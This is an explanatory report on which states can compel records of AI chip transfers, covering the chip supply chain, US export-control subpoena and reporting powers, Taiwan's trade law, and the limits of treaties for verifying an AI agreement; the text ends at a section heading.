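# Which states can compel records of AI chip transfers, and what an agreement loses when such states stay outside it

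## The records an AI chip leaves behind and who holds them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Its production spans several countries. Typically an American company designs it, a Taiwanese company manufactures it using Dutch machines, a South Korean company supplies the memory, and several more firms assemble, sell and ship the server that contains it. All of these companies keep paperwork. A transfer record is a document showing that chips changed hands or location, such as an invoice, a customs declaration or a shipping list with serial numbers. The record holder is the company or agency that keeps the record or controls access to it.

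The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China, and its investigators already need these records to find out where chips went. If states ever agree to limit AI development, some body or state will also have to verify that they comply. That verifier would want a chip ledger, which is a state-by-state account of chips made, moved, retired and held. Record holders will not volunteer everything the ledger needs, because sales records are commercially sensitive. Somebody therefore needs the power to compel, meaning the legal ability to order a record holder to produce records and to punish refusal. Who has this power, over whom, and for which records changes several times along a chip's route.

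### From order to data center

Suppose a data center operator in Malaysia orders a server with eight H100s. Nvidia, in California, designed the chip, and TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes it in a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands produces. The wafers are cut into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. TSMC then packages each die by joining it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, most of which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. A contract manufacturer fits eight finished chips into a server. A distributor sells the server, often from a transit state, which is one that chips pass through on the way to where they will be used. Customs officers clear the server, and the operator's staff install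 it in a rack.

| Step | Typical records | Holder and country | What the records prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Orders to the foundry, sales invoices | Nvidia, United States | How many chips Nvidia ordered, and which company bought them first |
| Lithography tools | Sales contracts, export licence files, service logs | ASML and the Dutch government, Netherlands | That a factory is able to make advanced chips |
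| Wafer fabrication and packaging | Production lot histories, test results, delivery notes | TSMC, Taiwan | That a die exists, works and left the plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | Delivery notes, invoices | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | How many memory stacks went to the packaging plant |
| Server assembly | Build sheets matching chip serial numbers to a server | Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, with plants in several countries | Which chips sat in which server when it left the factory |
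| Distribution | Invoices, buyers' statements about end use | Distributors and resellers, often in a transit state | A sale to a named buyer |
| Customs | Export and import declarations | Customs agencies on both sides of a border | That goods of a declared type and value crossed |
| Data center | Receiving logs, asset registers, repair records | The operator, in the country of use | That a machine stood in a certain hall on a certain date |

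The records in the upper half of the table can be used to estimate how many chips were made. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly sixty dies the size of an H100's, so 1,000 wafers can yield at most about 60,000 chips. Test results lower that figure by showing how many dies failed. Memory records provide a second limit. An H100 carries five working stacks, so a packaging plant that received 500,000 stacks for that model cannot have made more than 100,000 chips. To hide a large production run, two record holders in different countries would have to falsify their records consistently.

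TSMC has hundreds of customers, but the ten largest brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024, up from 68% in 2022, according to its *Form 20-F* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. These figures cover all of TSMC's business, including phone chips, not just AI chips. With TSMC's and the memory makers' books, a verifier could count H100s fairly well without knowing where any of them are.

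### Where the trail breaks

To trace a particular chip, a verifier has to combine several lists. The foundry identifies a die by its production lot and its position on the wafer. The finished chip gets a serial number, which the designer can match to the die. The server maker matches the chip's serial number to the server's, the distributor matches the server to a buyer, and the operator matches it to a rack. Each list belongs to a different company, usually in a different country. If any document gives a quantity, such as "200 servers", instead of serial numbers, the verifier can't trace a particular die to its user, even if every document is genuine.

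In its annual report for 2025, TSMC wrote that its role "inherently limits its visibility into the downstream use or user" of products containing its chips, and that it therefore cannot fully ensure that nobody diverts them. The 2024 report had nearly the same sentence, but it listed "business partners" rather than customers, alongside third parties, as the possible diverters. In the 2025 report, TSMC also added that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which a foundry may be unable to verify for itself. A foundry may therefore not know for certain whether a chip it is making falls under the controls, let alone what happens to it after delivery.

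This statement is a risk warning to investors, and TSMC has an obvious interest in being seen as unable to know where its chips end up. In October 2024 it told US and Taiwanese authorities that one type of chip it had made for a customer might have gone to a restricted entity or into such an entity's product. *TSMC: No Guarantee US Chips Won't Be Used in China* (Jackson, 2025) relays a Bloomberg report that the product was the Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei, and a Reuters report that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion. The possible fine gives TSMC a good reason to claim limited visibility, but the episode is also consistent with that claim. TSMC had stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, yet four years later its silicon reportedly turned up in a Huawei product.

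Jackson goes further and takes TSMC to be saying that it cannot identify who designed a chip, but the sentence about visibility concerns only use and users. A foundry at least knows who placed the order and who paid. It cannot tell from its own books whether the customer was buying for somebody else.

Nvidia is one step closer to the user, but it still has to estimate where its end customers are based. It sells directly to distributors, server makers, system integrators and cloud companies, and many of the firms that run the chips are "indirect" customers who buy from one of these. In *Segment Information*, part of its accounts for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers based in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter for everywhere else. Customers may also run their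 machines outside the country where they are based. These accounts are written for shareholders, and Nvidia may well hold better information in its warranty and support files, which is one reason a verifier would want to see more than the published figures.

Records get worse further down the chain, where some people falsify them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department could reliably tell who possessed AI chips after export. Smuggling typically begins with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, and the chips then pass through a string of resales. In one reported case that CNAS cites, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped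 them to China. Every record up to the installation could have been accurate when it was written.

The Malaysian case supports CNAS's criticism of paper records, although CNAS had reason to stress their failings because it was arguing for security features built into chips, such as a location check. An asset register proves where a machine was, but a verifier who wants to know where it is now needs a later record or a visit. Even a state with the power to compel records can obtain only those that exist. CNAS estimated that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while exposing one takes years of investigation. By then the company may have no office, staff or files left.

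### Making a rule and enforcing it

Some of these problems would shrink if one government could demand every list in the chain. International law restricts such demands, though less than people often suppose.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the three usual types of jurisdiction in a 2006 outline. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of its courts to decide cases. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to secure compliance, for instance by seizing papers or punishing someone who refuses to hand them over. A state may in many circumstances make rules about conduct abroad, but its officials may not enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. If a state had no authority to make a rule, it has no authority to enforce it.

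The classic case is the *Lotus*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch once he was in a Turkish port. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law permitting the prosecution, but the court disagreed. According to the International Law Commission's summary, it held that a state needs a permissive rule to act in another state's territory, but has broad discretion to act at home with respect to events abroad.

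The United States can adopt a rule requiring a chip distributor in Singapore to keep its invoices for a certain number of years, but it cannot send agents there to take them. It can penalize the distributor in the United States, if the distributor has anything to lose there.

Governments have never settled whether a court may order a company within its reach to hand over documents stored in another country. One view is that the court is acting entirely at home, because the order applies to a company within its reach. The opposing view is that the order gathers evidence on foreign soil without the consent of the state concerned. Some governments have passed blocking laws, which forbid people or companies to obey such orders.

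### Three handles on a record

In practice, a state can obtain a transfer record through its jurisdiction over its territory, the company or the goods. These three routes follow from the traditional scope of jurisdiction, which the United Nations outline *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) describes as persons, property and acts within a state's territory. The outline attributes the spread of jurisdiction beyond the border partly to the growing number of multinational corporations, and chip companies are a fair example of why.

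Territory gives a state its strongest power to compel records. If the file, or the person with the password, is inside the country, the state can order the record handed over, then impose a fine, then send the police, all without anyone else's permission. For TSMC's production records that state is above all Taiwan, and for a receiving log in Johor it is Malaysia.

A government can put pressure on a company that holds records if the company has a legal presence or something of value within its jurisdiction. At the end of 2025, TSMC listed wholly owned subsidiaries in North America, Europe and Japan. Its shares trade in New York, and it filed its annual report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026 (TSMC, 2026). These ties give foreign governments a local entity to address and interests to threaten, but they don't guarantee access to the records. A sales subsidiary in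 California may have no access to production logs in Hsinchu, and lawyers can argue at length over whether an order to the subsidiary also applies to the parent.

The third source of power is control over exports. A state that licenses an export can require companies to keep records, ask before reselling, and admit officials for an end-use check, which is a visit to confirm that the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The United States extends this power furthest through its foreign direct product rule, which treats certain goods made abroad with US technology as subject to US export law. Export conditions can reach companies with no presence in the licensing state, but they become harder to enforce with each resale. The fourth buyer of a server may never have seen the licence and may have no US assets. The state can still threaten to cut off future supplies, which is a serious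 threat to an established distributor but not to a shell company.

Failing to answer authorities' requests for information and documents in time is a serious risk even for a very large company. TSMC lists the loss of import or export permits, a suspension of production, and the inability to obtain critical chemicals among the possible consequences. The company says it has been cooperating since October 2024 with requests for documents about the diverted chip. It had notified both the US and the Taiwanese authorities, which have different means of obtaining the same files. TSMC does not state whether anyone formally ordered it to produce anything, so the episode is better evidence of how a company behaves under pressure than of what a court could obtain from an unwilling one.

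### Why an agreement binds only its parties

An international agreement could fill some of the gaps between these national powers by obliging each member to collect the records within its reach and pass them on. But it could bind only its members. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without that state's consent. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states.

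The commentary adds that the rule has exceptions. Under the Convention, an outside state can accept an obligation expressly and in writing, and a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do because they believe they are legally required to. Neither exception offers much to a verifier who needs records quickly. The first still requires the state's consent, and the second usually requires wide and settled practice, which does not exist for handing over chip invoices.

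A state normally becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its legislature. Signature, which comes earlier, usually shows only that the government accepts the text and means to proceed. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and has never ratified it, although it accepts much of the content as customary law. A state that only signs an AI agreement is likewise a non-party. Under the Convention, a signatory that has yet to ratify must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this falls well short of a duty to disclose its companies' records. It is doubtful whether Taiwan could join an ordinary treaty, because most governments do not recognize it as a state.

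Article 34 does not prevent the parties from using the leverage they already have. If the United States joined an agreement and Malaysia did not, American law would still reach as far into a Malaysian data center as it did before, through Nvidia, licence conditions and the threat to stop supplies. The power to demand the receiving log in Johor would remain with Malaysia.

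## What United States law can compel

The United States can compel more transfer records than any other government, mainly because most of the leading AI chip designers are American. It also applies its export law to chips that never enter the country, but legal authority over a chip does not guarantee access to its records. A chip in Johor may be subject to US law while a company outside the jurisdiction of US courts holds the records.

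### Subpoenas and inspections

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its enforcement section (50 U.S.C. § 4820) allows the Commerce Department to inspect and obtain the books and records of anyone subject to the Act. The department acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on commercial goods. BIS can issue a subpoena, a binding order to testify or hand over documents, without asking a judge. If the recipient refuses, BIS must ask a federal district court to enforce the subpoena, and the court holds a hearing before ordering compliance. Anyone who disobeys that order is in contempt and faces fines or jail.

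An American company has few grounds for contesting a federal agency's demand for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records because it suspects a violation, or just to assure itself that there was none. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could therefore audit Nvidia's exports without first finding a violation. It is less clear whether BIS could subpoena records solely to complete a treaty's chip ledger, since Congress granted the subpoena power for enforcing export controls. Congress would probably have to extend that power.

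A subpoena can only obtain records that the recipient has kept. Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the Act, requires companies to keep contracts, correspondence, notes, invoices, financial records and export control documents such as licences and shipping declarations. The duty applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in a covered transaction, including a freight forwarder acting for someone else. It also applies to people abroad if another provision of the Regulations requires them to keep records.

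Sellers must keep the records for five years from the latest of the export, any resale or diversion they know about, and the end of the transaction. Nvidia began shipping H100 systems in late 2022, so sellers may legally start destroying the earliest records in late 2027, when many of those chips will still be running. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requests a record before it is destroyed, the company must keep it even after the five years are up, unless it gets written permission to destroy it. Anyone who wants a ledger that starts with the first H100 has about a year left to get BIS to request those records.

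Part 762 also requires a company to make the records available for inspection and copying, at its own expense, when BIS asks. If the company does not cooperate, BIS can issue a subpoena and then go to court. Keeping no records is itself a violation. For violations of the Act generally, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a person who willfully breaks the law faces up to 20 years in prison.

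Domestic sales are a large gap in these powers. When Nvidia sells servers to a data center in Virginia, it exports nothing, so the export regulations do not normally require it to keep or report records of the sale. Nvidia will still have invoices for its accountants and the tax authorities, but export law gives the United States government no standing record of the chips inside the country.

### The grand jury

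When prosecutors suspect a crime, they have a stronger tool, the grand jury subpoena. A federal grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether the evidence justifies a serious charge. In practice, prosecutors write the subpoenas and issue them in the jury's name, and no judge reviews them beforehand. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a recipient who objects that the documents are irrelevant must show that there is no reasonable possibility they would help the investigation, which is hard to show when the investigation is secret.

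The power can extend to files abroad. In 1982 a grand jury in New York demanded records from Marc Rich, a Swiss commodities trading company that prosecutors suspected of evading US taxes together with its American subsidiary. The company objected that it was Swiss and that its records were in Switzerland. A federal judge fined it $50,000 a day until it complied, and an appeals court upheld the order in 1983, reasoning that the company had probably taken part in a scheme with effects in the United States. Swiss authorities then seized documents to keep them from leaving the country. The case was settled in 1984.

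Marc Rich had an American subsidiary and American assets, so the daily fine hurt. A chip distributor with neither could ignore such a fine. Prosecutors would also struggle to serve the subpoena, because federal law lets them serve one abroad only on US nationals and residents.

### A Taiwanese chip under American law

The Malaysian server contains eight H100s that TSMC made in Taiwan. The chips could have travelled to an assembly plant and on to Johor without entering the United States. The United States still claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this rule can apply even to an article with no American content.

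1. **Is the chip on the control list?** BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The main category for data center chips, 3A090.a, starts at 4,800 TPP. An H100 has about 15,800.
2. **Did American technology produce it?** The rule covers the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, which Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* defines as the immediate product of using it. A plant also counts if its essential equipment derives from such technology. Nvidia's design is American, and TSMC's factories depend on American tools, so the H100 qualifies more than once.
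3. **Does the rule cover the destination?** In its October 2023 form, which Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) summarizes, the rule applied worldwide to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The rule now covers AI chips going anywhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
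4. **Does this shipment need a licence?** Being subject to US law does not settle this. A sale to a Japanese university would ordinarily need no licence, while a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Japan would. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the duty follows the headquarters wherever the subsidiary operates, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports.

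The National Law Review (2026) notes that a foreign-made AI chip subject to the Regulations remains subject to them when it is built into a foreign-made board or server. A Taiwanese assembler, a Singaporean distributor and a Malaysian operator that handle the chip are therefore all handling goods under US export law. The United States can punish any of them for an unlicensed transfer if it discovers the transfer and can reach the offender.

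Even if Part 762 obliges a Singaporean reseller to keep its invoices, an American court can demand them only if it has authority over the reseller or somebody who controls its files. Conversely, a New York bank that handled payment for a chip must answer a grand jury subpoena even if the chip was never subject to US export law.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, BIS brought into force an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule makes companies send BIS information that the agency would previously have had to look for. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

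The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so it applies when a Malaysian distributor resells a server to a Malaysian operator. An applicant must tell BIS who is buying the chips, who will use them and for what, and BIS can attach conditions to its approval.

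Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt as recipients, provided that the exporter or reseller files monthly reports under a new section 743.10. The National Law Review gives the contents:

- the parties to the transaction and the ultimate parent of each
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, down to the paragraph
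- the product name and SKU, the seller's code for that version of the product
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the transaction date

Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, so the first ones, covering the last days of November, were due on 1 December. The reports are close to ideal for a chip ledger because quantity and TPP together give the total in H100-equivalents, which express any chip's computing power as a number of H100s. If an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary receives 2,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the report shows an addition of roughly 4,500 H100-equivalents.

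The reports have no field for serial numbers, however, so BIS can use them to add up what went to Malaysia but not to tell whether a server found in Shenzhen was part of that total. The reports also cover only exempt sales in five countries. Section 743.10 does not require a report for an unlicensed sale to a German company in Germany or for a sale in Virginia.

A foreign reseller may also have to file. BIS does not need a subpoena to require this, because a reseller that fails to report loses the exemption, and its sale then counts as one that needed a licence. This gives honest companies a strong reason to file. A smuggler can still file a false report naming an American parent, but the report would be in a US government database where investigators could find it.

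### Customer records from foreign data centers

The same rule deals with companies that rent chips. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy an H100 without a licence, but it could apparently use one in a Malaysian data center over the internet. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

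Under the new section 744.24, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will give companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. With B200s it is about 330 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch of 750 H100s.

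The threshold counts only the computing capacity that restricted customers can use. It applies to one data center or to several that operate as a linked pool. Under that wording, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in all, without any site exceeding the threshold. BIS would still object if the company used more than half of a site's capacity, because under an older provision it regards the chips as being "for" the remote user who uses most of them.

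The record-keeping requirement is in a note to the section. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), suppliers must "obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of those customers. A data center's refusal to provide this information is a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, and the supplier then needs a licence.

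BIS cannot order an operator in Johor to hand over its customer list. But the operator wants servers and its supplier wants to avoid a violation, so the operator gives the supplier a version of the list. If the supplier is in Texas, BIS can subpoena that version from the supplier.

The supplier may receive little information, since "sufficient information" could mean a spreadsheet of customers and their owners or just a signed assurance that somebody checked. The supplier usually cannot verify either, and it has the most leverage before delivery. Whoever ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. Their applications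 should provide the first official picture of this trade, at least for the operators that apply.

BIS also advises violators to submit a "voluntary self disclosure" (quoted by Holland & Knight), which normally comes with an account of the transactions and supporting documents. The advice covers chips bought mainly for a Chinese company's remote use, which BIS now maintains its October 2023 rule already restricted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks the idea that the ban had been there all along, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past deals contestable. The earlier advisory opinions give these criticisms some support. A company that agrees with them may prefer not to volunteer its records and to wait for BIS to prove its case.

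### Foreign companies and the files they control

An American order for foreign records can fail for several reasons, the most basic being that the court has no authority over the company. Congress gave BIS the power to subpoena "any person", but the subpoena provision does not mention service abroad. In the leading precedent, *FTC v. Compagnie de Saint-Gobain* (1980), the Federal Trade Commission had mailed a subpoena to a French company in Paris. An appeals court in Washington held that the agency could not do this without clear permission from Congress, because a subpoena, unlike a notice of a lawsuit, orders someone abroad to act.

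If a company has an American office, the government can serve an order for records there. Courts then ask whether the office has "possession, custody or control" of the documents. A parent company normally controls the files of a subsidiary it owns outright. If Dell, in Texas, sells servers through a wholly owned company in Singapore, it cannot withhold the invoices just because they are in Singapore.

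The test is less useful for getting a foreign parent's records through its American subsidiary. TSMC's sales subsidiary is in California, where federal courts follow *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). In that case the appeals court refused to make an American accounting firm obtain documents from its Swiss affiliate, because the firm had no legal right to demand them. Some courts elsewhere, notably in New York, require only a practical ability to get the documents. A subsidiary that routinely retrieves production data from Hsinchu to answer customers' questions would have a weaker case for refusing there. The government could also try to serve the parent, whose shares trade in New York and which is building factories in Arizona, but it would have to show how those ties relate to the records it wants.

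Even a court with authority over the company and its files may hesitate if production would offend another government. The standard comes from *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1987. A light aircraft built by two French state-owned companies had crashed in Iowa, and the injured sued. The manufacturers argued that the plaintiffs had to request documents in France through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad, and that French law forbade them to answer otherwise. The Court held that the treaty procedure was optional and that a foreign prohibition does not remove an American court's power to order production. It told judges to weigh several considerations instead:

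- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether the party can get it another way
- whether refusal would harm important US interests more than production would harm those of the foreign state

Suppose BIS wanted TSMC's test results for the wafers that yielded a particular batch of H100s. The request is specific and the United States would cite national security, both of which favor disclosure. But the information originated in Taiwan, whose government has a serious interest in protecting its most important company's secrets, and Nvidia can supply much of it. A demand for every customer's production records since 2022 would be weaker on nearly every factor. Since *Aérospatiale* was a civil lawsuit, judges also have some room to treat a government investigation more generously, and American courts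 commonly order production in the end. But a company's lawyers can contest each factor, which takes months.

### Licences as leverage

BIS often gets better results by threatening to withhold chips. A company on its Entity List cannot receive the goods that the listing covers without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For a server maker or cloud operator, this can be much worse than a fine, and BIS can list a company without serving a subpoena or winning a case.

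The United States can win concessions from a foreign company by cutting it off from American suppliers. In April 2018 BIS did this to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for making false statements after an earlier export case. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accept for ten years a compliance team chosen by BIS. No US court could have imposed such a team on a company in Shenzhen. But the leverage came too late for some of the records, because ZTE had previously assigned employees to delete records of sales to Iran from its databases, according to its guilty plea.

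A milder version is the Unverified List, for companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. To receive even goods that need no licence, a listed company must first sign a statement agreeing to end-use checks and to hand over its Part 762 records on request. In October 2022 BIS announced that when a foreign government blocks a check, it will wait 60 days before starting the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, and another 60 days before starting to move it to the Entity List. A company can therefore lose its supplies because its government refused a check, which gives it a reason to lobby that government.

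The November rule applies similar pressure to states. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers licences for the five countries, it will weigh how well each cooperates on enforcement, the National Law Review reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Malaysia might well find it easier to let inspectors see a few receiving logs than to risk these measures.

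Licences can even produce records from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell some H200-class chips to Chinese buyers, subject to customer checks and a cap tied to the exporter's shipments to American customers. To apply the cap, the Bureau needs the exporter's domestic sales figures, which export controls would not otherwise provide. Chinese law may forbid buyers to cooperate with some of the customer checks.

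Leverage also has limits, as a Commerce Department request from September 2021 shows. During that year's chip shortage, the department asked semiconductor companies around the world for data on inventories, orders and customers, and Secretary Gina Raimondo hinted at compulsion if they refused. TSMC responded by the November deadline but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data, which is what a chip ledger would need most. The response still satisfied Washington, though the shortage was a weaker reason to threaten TSMC than a suspected diversion to Huawei would be.

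### What an order would yield

The times below are rough estimates based on how these procedures work. They assume that the record exists and that the holder does not destroy it.

| Record | Likely result of a US order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence files and section 743.10 reports | Immediate | BIS already has them |
| Nvidia's foundry orders, sales invoices and serial-number lists | Weeks | The holder is in California |
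| Sales records of American server makers, including wholly owned foreign subsidiaries | Weeks to a few months | The parent controls the files |
| Customer checks that a foreign data center gave to an American supplier | Weeks, but possibly thin | The supplier has a copy |
| TSMC's production lots and test results | Months to years if TSMC resists | Disputes over control of the files and Taiwan's interests |
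| Delivery notes from SK Hynix and Samsung | Months to years if they resist | American subsidiaries, but Korean parents and files |
| Invoices of a foreign distributor with an American office | Months, sometimes never | The office may not control the files |
| Receiving logs of a Malaysian operator with no American presence | Nothing | No court has authority over the holder; supply threats may work |
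| Malaysian customs declarations | Nothing | A foreign government's own files |
| Papers of a dissolved shell company | Nothing | Nobody is left to order |

The slow rows are less damaging than they look, because trading partners keep their own records of the same transactions. Nvidia records what it ordered from TSMC and what arrived, so BIS can count Nvidia's chips without taking TSMC to court. This doesn't work for a chip whose designer is Chinese, like the one that reportedly ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B, so TSMC's records matter much more in such cases.

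A verifier would also need the United States to pass the records on. The Export Control Reform Act protects licensing and enforcement information from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. The Secretary could presumably make that finding for a treaty body. Grand jury material is harder to share. The secrecy rule lets a court release it to a foreign court or prosecutor for a criminal investigation, but has no exception for an international inspectorate. To supply a verifier regularly, the United States would have to collect the records through BIS, even where a prosecutor could get them faster.

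## What the producing and transit states can compel

Other governments can easily get many of the records that the United States can obtain only slowly, or not at all, because the companies holding them are in those governments' territory. It is less certain that their laws require companies to keep the right records, or punish them much for refusing to hand them over.

Export laws in these states usually require companies to get a permit and keep end-use papers only for goods on a control list. For each state, a verifier would therefore want to know whether the list includes AI chips, what records companies must keep and for how long, who may demand those records, and what the penalty is for not complying.

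### Why it matters whether there is an offense

A trade ministry can usually ask an exporter for papers without suspecting it of anything, much as BIS can, but the ministry's powers usually cover only exporters and importers. Police and prosecutors generally need to suspect a crime before they can search a warehouse, seize a phone or order a bank to produce payment records. If sending AI chips to China isn't a crime in that state, they must find a different offence to investigate, such as a false customs declaration or fraud on the server maker.

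If a trader in Taipei truthfully declares that he is exporting AI servers to Shanghai, the police may have no case to open. If he falsely gives the destination as Japan, they have a case, but they must suspect the lie before they can collect the papers that would prove it. The case will also depend on what he told customs, and prosecutors may have little reason to find out where the servers are now.

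### Lists that measure the wrong thing

Most of these states base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty governments agree on which military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS on the law as it stood in early 2025, every member, including Russia, must consent to an addition, and adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular country.

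The list covers powerful computers, but it measures them by their speed with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for simulations. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The threshold is 70 trillion operations a second, after multiplying the speed by 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the type of processor. According to Nvidia's published specifications, eight H100s perform about 270 trillion, which becomes 82 or 245 trillion after weighting, so a server containing them is over the threshold either way. Eight of the newer B300s perform only about 10 trillion, because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit capacity in favor of AI work. A B300 server can therefore fall outside the international list, even though American law controls it more tightly than an H100 server.

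A state can add AI chips to its own export control list without waiting for other states. CSIS found that US allies generally had the legal authority to do so, and attributed the lack of matching controls as much to enforcement capacity and willingness as to legal authority. The allies lacked an equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so their control over goods mostly ends when the goods leave the country. CSIS notes that when Japan began requiring licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

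### Taiwan's power to demand records

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs controls exports under the *Foreign Trade Act* (2019). Article 24 allows the ministry's trade administration to ask any exporter or importer for documents about its business, and to carry out inspections. The administration can do this even if the goods aren't on the control list and it doesn't suspect wrongdoing. TSMC is an exporter, so the administration could apparently demand its production lot histories and delivery notes if it did so "for management purposes". Lawyers could argue about whether filling in an international chip ledger is such a purpose.

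A company that refuses risks a warning, a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million (roughly $2,000 to $92,500), or a ban on trading for between a month and a year. The maximum fine equals about half a minute of TSMC's revenue. A ban would hurt the company far more, but it would also halt Taiwan's most important exports. Article 31 also lets a suspended company complete deals it made before the ban, once the administration has verified them. TSMC's need to stay on good terms with the government is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fine or the ban.

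The Act imposes further duties for "strategic high-tech" goods, meaning those on the control list. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) set out these duties. An exporter must apply for a permit, declare the end use and end user truthfully, and provide a written assurance from the buyer or a certificate from the buyer's government. If the goods came from a country that requires its approval for re-export, the exporter normally has to submit that approval too. The exporter must keep the documents for five years and, on request, hand over those that concern the goods' "eventual movement".

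That phrase describes much of what a chip ledger needs. Taiwanese accounting law already requires companies to keep invoices for at least five years, so for listed goods the useful additions are the end-use papers and the duty to account for what happened later. A server maker may still have no record of the third resale. The ministry can also have few records, because exporters with an approved compliance program can get a three-year permit covering several countries and buyers, and they keep the re-export approvals themselves in case the administration wants to inspect them.

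The US government holds some of the relevant records. After BIS announced its November rule, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs said that Taiwanese manufacturers mostly build to order and that the American customer applies for any US licence, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Taiwan could therefore know that a server had left the country but not have the licence application that identifies its intended user.

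### Why sending AI chips to China was not itself a crime

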